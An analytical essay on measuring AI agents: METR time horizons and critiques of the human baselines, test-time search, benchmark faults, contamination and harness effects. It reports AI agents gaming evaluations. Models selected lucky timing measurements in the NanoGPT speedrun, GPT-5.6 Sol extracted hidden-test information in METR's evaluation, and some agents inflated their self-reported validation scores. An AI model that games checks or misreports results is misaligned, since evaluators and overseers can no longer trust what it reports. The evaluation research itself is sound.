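A flat stretch would be a bigger problem among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond a day of human time. If it levelled off, a modest improvement in agents could lengthen horizons from days to weeks, and if it rose more steeply, horizons could stall while agents kept improving. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating human time from model performance, to avoid timing people on every new benchmark. Flat stretches would be a problem for that method too, because where difficulty doesn't rise with human time, a model's results can't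 distinguish a two-minute task from a half-hour one.

### Whose time sets the scale?

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to METR's human times. He calculates that most tasks longer than a minute had about three successful timings each. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers earned more. It also paid bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. Witkin concludes that the human times are too long, which inflates METR's time horizons.

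METR's paper describes a different effect of the same payments. People earned most by succeeding, so they had a reason to guess quickly or to abandon a hard task for one that suited them better. METR excludes those failed attempts, so the remaining times come from the people who found the task easiest. Unlike the hourly pay, this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, which people failed more than half the time. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

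Witkin's best evidence is a small comparison in METR's own paper. METR gave outside contractors some real problems from its software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's fix still needed changes.

METR accepts the difference and advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the headline figure less impressive. If the small comparison holds for other tasks, a 16-hour horizon may correspond to one to three hours of work for an expert on familiar code.

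Witkin also criticizes the tasks. METR itself lists how they differ from ordinary work. A program scores them, they involve no other people or agents, few penalize a single mistake, and their surroundings don't change while the agent works. When METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness", no model at the time passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR answers that scores on the messier tasks were lower but rose at a similar rate. Witkin also estimates that nearly two thirds of the task families he could check were public or had public solutions, so models may have seen the answers in training.

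*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite criticism of the human data, arguing that comparing agents with people's actual success rates would show faster progress. METR's human participants passed only about half of the 90-minute tasks, so requiring agents to pass half of the eight-hour tasks holds them to a higher standard. METR considers the human success rate artificially low because so many participants gave up for reasons unrelated to the tasks' difficulty.

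Defenders of the trend often say that errors in the human times don't matter because they affect every model equally. If every time were five times too long, every horizon would also be five times too long, and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin answers that the errors probably aren't uniform. Expert knowledge may save hours on a long task but almost no time on a ten-second one, so correcting the times would shorten the long tasks most and slow the apparent growth. In a reply to readers on Transformer, which published his essay, he said that METR's graph should not change people's views at all.

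That claim is too strong for the long-run trend. Suppose the times are right for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. Kwa puts the range of task lengths at roughly ten-thousandfold, or 13.3 doublings. Correcting the error would reduce this to 11 doublings, so a doubling time of four months would become about five.

Witkin's objection is stronger when applied to recent growth. If the times are right for one-hour tasks but a task rated at 16 hours really takes 3.2, then an agent whose measured horizon rose from one hour to 16 has made 1.7 doublings instead of four. A measured doubling time of four months would really be more than nine. METR can't rule this out, because it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite and estimated the rest. Kwa reports that his colleague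 Tom Cunningham raised the same concern. If METR has systematically misjudged the length of its long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

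## How much does longer search at test time raise scores?

A time horizon doesn't show how much computation or calendar time an agent used to reach it. METR (2026) lists as a limitation that its method doesn't fully specify how much of either agents and people may use. With more of both, an agent can try several solutions, check and revise them, and keep the best one. This *test-time search* can raise scores a lot. On MLE-bench, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each and in 34.1% with eight. The gains usually shrink as the search goes on, and they depend on whether the agent can recognise its best solution.

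### Starting over

The simplest kind of search is to run the agent several times from scratch and keep the best result. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 16.9%, the formula gives a 77% chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds, more than twice the 34.1% that Chan and colleagues measured. It overestimates because it assumes the agent has the same chance in every competition. If the agent instead had an even chance of a medal in 34% of competitions and no chance in the rest, it would win medals in 17% of all competitions with one attempt and just under 34% with eight. Real competitions surely aren't divided so neatly, but retries seem to help mainly on tasks the agent already solves some of the time.

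GPT-4o followed the same pattern. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six. If it had been equally likely to win a medal in every competition, six attempts would have raised the rate to 42%. GPT-4o's rate with six attempts was about the same as o1-preview's with one.

To get these figures, Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times on each competition and calculated how often a random selection of eight runs would include a medal. For a competition with *c* medals in *n* runs, the estimate is

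pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. A competition with a single medal in 16 runs counts as 50% in pass@8, because half of all selections of eight include the lucky run. The measure also assumes that somebody can pick out that run. The benchmark's grader can, since it has the answers, but an agent working on a new problem doesn't.

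Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a single run of 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and let it write ten times as many candidate programs. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, well below the 17.0% from six separate 24-hour attempts. The comparison favours the separate attempts, though, because they took 144 hours in total and the grader chose the best of the six, while GPT-4o had to choose the final answer itself in the 100-hour run.

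Adding graphics processors made no clear difference to GPT-4o's results. It won medals in 9.1% of competitions with none, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, which are differences within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two processors and found no attempt to use the second.

### Revising and branching

An agent can use what it learned from one attempt to improve the next instead of starting over. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, includes the task of reproducing the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. A GPT-5.5 agent worked on it for 12 hours and submitted 224 versions. Only 27 of them raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point, but over the whole run that score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

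The agent made its largest jump after general changes to its signal processing had stopped helping. The grader scored each part of the analysis separately, and the weakest part was the estimate of the two black holes' speeds and separation. The agent concentrated on that estimate and raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0 in 17 submissions. This improvement depended on feedback that restarting the agent would have discarded.

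Revision has its own danger, which is that the agent may spend hours polishing a poor first idea. A *tree search* reduces this risk by keeping several candidates and deciding which one to develop next. AIDE, the harness behind the best MLE-bench results in 2024, works this way. As Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) explain in *AIDE*, each candidate is a complete program, and a fixed rule chooses among three actions:

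1. If the tree doesn't yet have enough first drafts, the model outlines a new approach and writes a program for it.
2. If a program has crashed and hasn't reached the limit on repairs, the model reads the error messages and fixes it.
3. Otherwise, the model usually takes the best working program and makes one change, such as a different training method, so that the effect of the change is easy to measure.

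AIDE runs each new program and records its *validation score*, which measures how well the program predicts examples held back from training. When time runs out, AIDE submits the program with the highest validation score.

Suppose AIDE writes three drafts. The first scores 0.78, the second crashes and the third scores 0.81. AIDE repairs the second draft, which then scores 0.83, so it becomes the base for the next change. That change lowers the score to 0.80. AIDE keeps the result in the tree but goes back to the 0.83 program and tries a different change. At each step the model receives a summary of earlier attempts instead of the full record, so its input stays short even after hundreds of programs.

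Jiang and colleagues tested AIDE on 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data. With GPT-4 Turbo, AIDE beat the median human in eight of them. The same model beat the median in none when it ran in AutoGPT, a harness that makes a plan and carries it out. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tree search, because the two harnesses also differ in their prompts and error handling.

Tree search may not be necessary. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and found that a simple hill-climber, which keeps revising its current best solution, nearly matched the best tree search. The hill-climber tended to do better on tasks where many different changes would help, while branching tended to do better where few would. Agents that used more computation or tried more varied solutions did not do significantly better. AIDE is close to a hill-climber once it has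 written its first drafts, since it nearly always works on the best program.

### Choosing by a noisy score

Any search that keeps its highest-scoring candidate will tend to overestimate how good that candidate is. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs that would all get 80% on the real test, and chance moves each validation score up or down by about one percentage point (one standard deviation). The highest validation score will be about 82.5%. With 1,000 programs it will be about 83.2%. The best validation score therefore tends to rise with longer search even if the programs aren't improving. If the programs do differ in quality, chance can also lead the agent to pick a worse one over a better one.

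On MLE-bench, agents miss many medals by submitting worse programs than others their search has already produced. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which selecting each agent's final program by test score instead of validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Agents can't do this in practice because they don't have the test answers.

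Validation scores can also be unreliable for reasons other than chance. In many harnesses the agent calculates its own validation scores, so a bug in its code can inflate them, and some agents raise the reported score without improving the program. Agents may also split the data differently for each candidate, which makes the scores hard to compare.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent, AIRA2, scores candidate programs in a separate process instead of letting the model score them. It splits the labelled data once and uses the same split for every candidate. The model trains its programs on 80% of the data. The separate process uses another 10% to score candidates during the search and the last 10% to choose the final one. The model receives the search scores but never sees the labels used to compute them.

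On 30 MLE-bench competitions, AIRA2 reached an average percentile of 81.5 among human entrants after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72 hours. The strongest earlier agent reached 72.7. Tripling the time added only 1.6 points, though AIRA2 had less room to improve near the top of the ranking. AIRA2 runs on eight GPUs, so a 24-hour run uses 192 GPU-hours, compared with 24 for an agent on one GPU. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that AIRA2 also beats earlier agents when it uses only 24 GPU-hours.

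They conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, made earlier agents get worse during long searches. If that is right, better scoring should let agents search longer without getting worse. An agent that asks for a validation score after every change could in principle tune its model to that particular validation sample. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why this effect stays small in ordinary research.

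### EdgeBench and the shape of progress

EdgeBench tests how scores rise over a much wider range of work. Of its 134 tasks, 39 are in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. The recorded estimates of expert time average 57.2 hours per task and go up to 320. ByteDance's researchers looked for tasks that reward repeated revision and on which no current agent could reach the maximum score, so the benchmark probably favours longer search.

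The agent works in one container, where it can run its own tests without limit. To get an official score, it submits its work to a second container that holds the hidden tests, and on many tasks it must wait before submitting again. The harness also scores the work at fixed intervals without telling the agent. Five models attempted every task three times, for 12 hours each time. The scores below, out of 100, are averages of the best result up to each time shown.

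| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Each model earned between 69% and 76% of its final score in the first two hours. The choice of model mattered more than the extra time. GPT-5.5 scored higher after four hours than GPT-5.4 did after twelve, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reached the score Claude Opus 4.8 had after two hours.

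*EdgeBench* describes these rising averages with a *log-sigmoid* curve:

*S* = *M* / (1 + (*m*/*t*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is how long the agent has worked, *M* is the score at which the curve levels off, *m* is the time at which the agent reaches half of *M*, and *β* sets how steeply the score climbs. METR's success curve has the same mathematical form, but its *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and success falls as *t* grows.

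A rough fit to the published scores for Claude Opus 4.8 gives *M* = 54.5, *m* = 0.82 hours and *β* = 1.03. The curve is within 0.3 points of every published average. If the curve held beyond 12 hours, another 12 hours would add about 1.6 points, whereas going from two hours to four added 6.7.

The curve fits the scores of all five models very closely, with an *R*² (the share of variation it accounts for) of at least 0.997 for each. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12-hour run with a typical error below one point. *R*² was at least 0.993 in longer tests, which ran for 28 hours on 80 tasks with four models and for 72 hours on 18 tasks with two models.

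They offer a theory of why the curve has this shape. A task consists of many connected parts, and solving one part makes its neighbours easier to solve. Early in a run, progress is slow because the agent has solved little that it can build on. Late in a run, it is slow because little remains to solve. If *x* is the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned, this gives

d*x* / d(ln *t*) = *β* *x* (1 − *x*)

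and the solution to that equation is the log-sigmoid. The logarithm of time comes from a further assumption, that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do.

Almost any flexible S-shaped curve will fit these scores well, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. The close fit is therefore only limited support for the theory. Three other S-curves had typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line in the logarithm of time did clearly worse, at 0.717, but it also had one fewer adjustable parameter. The data show that progress slows down, but they are little help in deciding which S-curve is right.

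The law also describes individual tasks poorly. Individual runs had long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, and the fit got worse when the researchers averaged over fewer tasks. They warn that the law could fail where one obstacle blocks all later progress, and that the fitted ceiling applies only to the conditions they tested. Claude Opus 4.8 might therefore exceed its fitted ceiling of 54.5 under other conditions, such as with a better harness.

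A longer context raised scores even though the model could also keep notes and files outside it. On 42 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a context of a million tokens than with 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

EdgeBench also compares models released at different dates, using 18 tasks on which their first attempts scored about the same. The score gain over two hours grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A fit to the leading models estimates that this gain doubled about every three months. Newer models also improved their scores with a larger share of their submissions. The exact rate of growth is uncertain because the comparison covers less than a year and a small part of the benchmark.

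### Does a long run beat many short ones?

Random retries can raise an agent's best-so-far score, so a rising score doesn't show that the agent is learning from its earlier attempts. ByteDance's researchers tested whether earlier work helped by running Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run averaged 43.0, about seven points more than the best of six separate two-hour runs, which averaged 36.1. *Beyond Final Scores* similarly found that six of seven models did better when they kept their history. But two hours is short for tasks that might take an expert a week, and the gap might be smaller against two runs of six hours each.

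Another way to judge a long run is to compare its rate of improvement with that of pure retries. Suppose two copies of an agent attempt the same task. One makes two independent tries, the other makes one, and each keeps its best. The best of the three tries is equally likely to be any of them, so the first copy wins two times in three. With *a* tries against *b*, the chance is

P(first copy wins) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

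This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the number of tries as each side's strength. On the Elo scale from chess, every doubling of the number of tries adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, so a graph of the rating against the logarithm of time is a straight line. An agent whose rating climbs more steeply than this line is gaining more from its time than it would from retries, but if the rating climbs less steeply, fresh starts might be a better use of the remaining hours.

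AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, a 2022 programming contest, allows this comparison for both people and agents. Contestants had two weeks to write a program that scored as many points as possible by drawing rectangles on a grid of dots, and coding agents were not yet widely available. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 later attempted the same problem in five continuous 24-hour runs each. Both improved quickly in the first few hours, then more slowly than pure retries would, and levelled off by the end of the day. The top human contestants improved more slowly at first but kept improving for days, faster than retries would predict, and finished far ahead.

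This result comes from one puzzle, and no agent ran for more than a day. The human groups are the top 10 and top 50 in the final standings, which excludes most of the people who got stuck. Their curves therefore exaggerate how steadily a typical contestant improves. The result doesn't contradict the EdgeBench experiment, because an agent can learn enough in its first hours to beat a series of restarts and still stop improving later.

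### When people become better value

METR had seen a similar crossover in RE-Bench, its 2024 suite of machine-learning research tasks. Agents did better than people when both had a small budget, but worse when both had a large one. Jiang and colleagues note that on one task, writing fast code for a graphics processor, the final solution from AIDE, one of the harnesses tested, beat the human experts' even when they had more time. These results come from models that are two years old, but in July 2026 METR still considered the general pattern a good description of agents.

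METR now measures the crossover as an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is usually cheaper below that budget and the person above it. Unlike a time horizon, this measure includes the cost of the model and of the experiments the agent runs.

METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. In two years and 82 records, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. METR settled on an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

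Six models then started from the 78th record, set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 and five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again, because they had been selecting lucky measurements. Their expenditure horizon was therefore zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

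The horizon depends heavily on what METR assumes about the cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that the measure is still useful for ranking models, though GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead at the lowest human cost. The speedups are small and don't depend on the assumption. METR puts the total cost of the volunteers' work at about $250,000.

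Even when an agent beats a person at a budget of $1,000, running it a second time may add little. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so once one run has found them, the next has little left to discover. Retries on MLE-bench soon stop helping for a similar reason, because the agent has already won most of the competitions it can win. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its program, and most were different combinations of the same few settings. The project's maintainer praised its faster data loading but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and rejected the rest mainly because they relied on quirks of the speedrun's exact finish line.

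Several features of the test may have limited the agents' results. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents always had 32 graphics processors available and used them freely. METR expects a better harness to cut the cost but doubts that it would produce much larger speedups. The starting program already contained some improvements that other agents had made. The Decoder points out in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become…* that the tests left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. METR also tested agents only on their own, so the horizon doesn't measure how much they could speed up a person working with them.

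### Keeping lessons between tasks

An agent can also save search time by using lessons stored from earlier tasks. HASTE's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from 40.9% to 77.3% after a second round, in which it retried the competitions it had failed with more stored lessons. The added lessons may not explain the whole gain, because HASTE also got a second attempt. The comparison also doesn't show how HASTE performs without lessons, since it already had between 5 and 59 when it started each competition in the first round.

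Other results also suggest that the lessons helped. HASTE reached its best score after an average of 7.8 revisions in the second round, compared with 16.3 in the first. It kept 42% of its attempted changes when it had at most 15 lessons, and 85% when it had more than 50. But the competitions differed between these groups, so the lessons may not explain the whole difference.

Kim and colleagues tested the lessons more directly on eight competitions, with the same model and the same limit on revisions each time. HASTE won medals in all eight when it loaded only the relevant lessons, and in five when it loaded none. It also won five medals when it loaded all 159 lessons, but used twice as many output tokens as with none. Kim and colleagues suggest that irrelevant advice made the useful parts harder to find and left the model less room for its own work. In one competition, the irrelevant advice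 also led the agent to keep trying a language model too large for the machine's memory.

The relevant lessons included notes from HASTE's own earlier attempts at the same competitions. The second round of the main test had left those notes out. The perfect score is therefore stronger evidence that it helps to have seen a problem before than that lessons carry over to new problems. Kim and colleagues also ran each version only once per competition. Even if the lessons made no difference, a gap of eight medals to five in their favour would occur by chance about one time in ten.

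## What distorts a score?

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI examined the problems that models kept failing and found that many of the tests were faulty. A score can also be too high if the model saw the answers in training or the agent cheated, and it can rise or fall a lot when the harness changes.

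### Faulty tasks

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report or request, along with the code from before the developers changed it, and has to make the requested change. The grader then runs tests the agent never sees, including those the developers wrote for their own solution. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

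OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that the model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One description covers only one of three bugs that the developers fixed together, but the tests cover all three.

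Faults like these cap honest scores. If a share *f* of the tasks is impossible to pass and an agent solves a share *q* of the rest, then

score = (1 − *f*) × *q*

With 82 impossible problems out of 500, *f* is 16.4%, and an agent that solved every sound problem would score 83.6%. A score of 74.9% would mean solving 89.6% of the sound problems, and a score of 80.9% would mean solving 96.8%. The six-point rise in the published score would then correspond to a drop of more than two thirds in the failure rate on sound problems, from 10.4% to 3.2%.

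That calculation assumes agents never pass a faulty problem, but they do. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. Mercor, which sells training data, reports a score of 98.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 on its results page, *APEX Benchmarks*. At that rate the model fails about nine problems in 500, so it must pass at least 73 of the 82 faulty ones. A strong model might guess some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but it seems unlikely to guess that many unless it has seen some of the answers.

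OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. Over eight months, starting before that recommendation, leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task confirmed 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so some of those may also be broken.

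Some of these faults raise scores because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. The other faults affect 23% to 25% of tasks. If all of those tasks were impossible, no honest agent could score above about 77%, yet the best score was already 80.3%. So a "broken" task isn't always impossible, and the share of broken tasks alone doesn't show how far a score is off.

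Repairing a benchmark's faulty tasks changes scores even when the models haven't improved. Snorkel AI lists 28 repaired tasks in version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Eight had allowed too little memory, processing power or time for even the reference solution to finish reliably. In another, the instructions asked for one database language but the tests expected a different one. Several tasks that no model had solved became solvable after the repairs. The effect on overall scores is less certain, but a social-media post collected on the site backlist puts it at 6 to 12 points for every model. If that is right, comparing an old model's score on version 2.0 with a new model's on version 2.1 would overstate progress by about that much. The Terminal-Bench team has since adopted software-style numbered releases and a procedure for carrying results over from one release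 to the next.

Faulty tests also make it hard to rank the best agents. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the score gaps between neighbouring agents in the top ten were smaller than the errors in the tests. Hu attributes much of the benchmarks' saturation to pass/fail grading, not to a lack of hard tasks. In a new run of Terminal-Bench, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests did not measure. A harder pass/fail test would only postpone the problem, so Hu proposes graded credit, with cost reported separately.

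### Contamination

Contamination raises scores, because a model that saw a solution in training may be able to recall it. SWE-bench is especially exposed, since its problems and their fixes are public. To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question three other models about each problem over 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so from the problem's ID alone. During an ordinary attempt at another problem, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting that the hidden tests required but the description didn't specify.

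These results prove that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how much that raised their scores. A rough guess for GPT-5.2 is 6.2 percentage points, which is what the 31 nearly impossible problems it solved added to its score. The best score had gained about as much in the previous six months. The true effect could be smaller, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of those problems without remembering anything, or larger, because it may also have remembered answers to easier ones.

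The most direct defence is to use *held-out* tasks, which the evaluators never publish. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)* describes a set built from the private code of start-ups. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software based on the code to release it on the same terms. Scale AI expects these licences to reduce the risk that models have trained on the tasks. OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for faults, and both of OpenAI's audits covered public tasks.

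Keeping only a few tasks private offers limited protection against memorisation. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Three of its 25 programs are private. Early checks suggest that the results don't come mainly from memorised code, but the researchers can't rule out that it helps.

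Evaluators can also rotate tasks, as Agents' Last Exam does. A model can't have trained on tasks written after its training ended, but the new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones.

This is the difficulty with the most striking figures on contamination. Mercor wrote 99 new tasks to extend Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Mercor gives three leading models scores on both sets:

| Model | Original tasks | New tasks | Difference |
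|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.5% | 47.5% | 36.0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.4% | 45.8% | 39.6 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 84.6% | 45.5% | 39.1 points |

The new tasks may be harder than the original public ones, so the gap in scores does not by itself show that the models remembered the public tasks. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* gives the harness, time limit and number of runs for the original tasks, but no evidence that the new ones match them in difficulty. All three models also drop by similar amounts, as they would if the new tasks were harder.

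Mercor's other extensions show that difficulty varies. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions, Claude Opus 5 scores 52.0% on the original questions and 61.0% on Mercor's. Contamination can't explain a higher score on new questions, so Mercor's are probably easier. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores almost the same on both sets (82.9% and 82.7%), while Claude Fable 5 falls from 95.9% to 78.7%. A drop in only one model is better evidence of contamination, since harder tasks should lower both models' scores. But Mercor added only 50 tasks there, so the new scores are uncertain by several points.

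Contamination may account for part of the 36-point gap on Terminal-Bench, but the published figures can't show how much. Mercor has a commercial interest in the question because it sells new expert-written tasks to companies that train models.

### Cheating

Undetected cheating also raises scores. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In its June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task.

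METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it counts those runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR's alternative analyses of Claude Opus 4.6 changed its estimate by little more than one doubling. Cheating has such a large effect because only a few tasks are long enough to show where a strong model begins to fail. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data on several of those tasks, so the confidence interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

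Counting cheating as success would credit the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure is sensible but can underestimate ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Cheating that METR failed to detect would instead overestimate ability. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

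METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators may find different cheating rates for the same model. Benchmark builders can prevent some cheating by separating the grader from the agent, as Li and colleagues did for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, but somebody has to read the records of the runs to catch the rest.

### The harness

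On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two results come from different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens long histories through *compaction*, which replaces the earlier record with a summary.

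OpenAI had already argued for those features in July, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran that experiment on its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra point the same way:

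| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
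| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with reasoning effort set to the maximum. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' results in the Standard harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with that 7.8%, which attributes the new harness's effect to the new model. The 99.9% is more useful for judging what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software. To compare it fairly with a rival's score, ARC Prize would need to test the rival with its own developer's features too.

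The Standard harness is the same for every model but may not suit them all equally. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so losing that reasoning could lower their scores more than it would for a model trained differently. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them.

Choosing among settings can also raise a headline score slightly. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays a report that OpenAI's draft announcement listed 98.6% for Astra and the published version 99.9%. Those figures match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort. A developer who reports the best of several settings benefits from luck, just as an agent does when it keeps the best of several attempts. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy blamed changes in the launch figures on "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different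 conditions to find the highest score.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Finding out whether harness effects are common requires testing more than one model on more than one benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The study made 21,730 attempts, for about $40,000, on shared infrastructure that recorded every model call and its cost. It used a harness designed for the specific benchmark in most cases, and on three benchmarks it also tried a general-purpose one.

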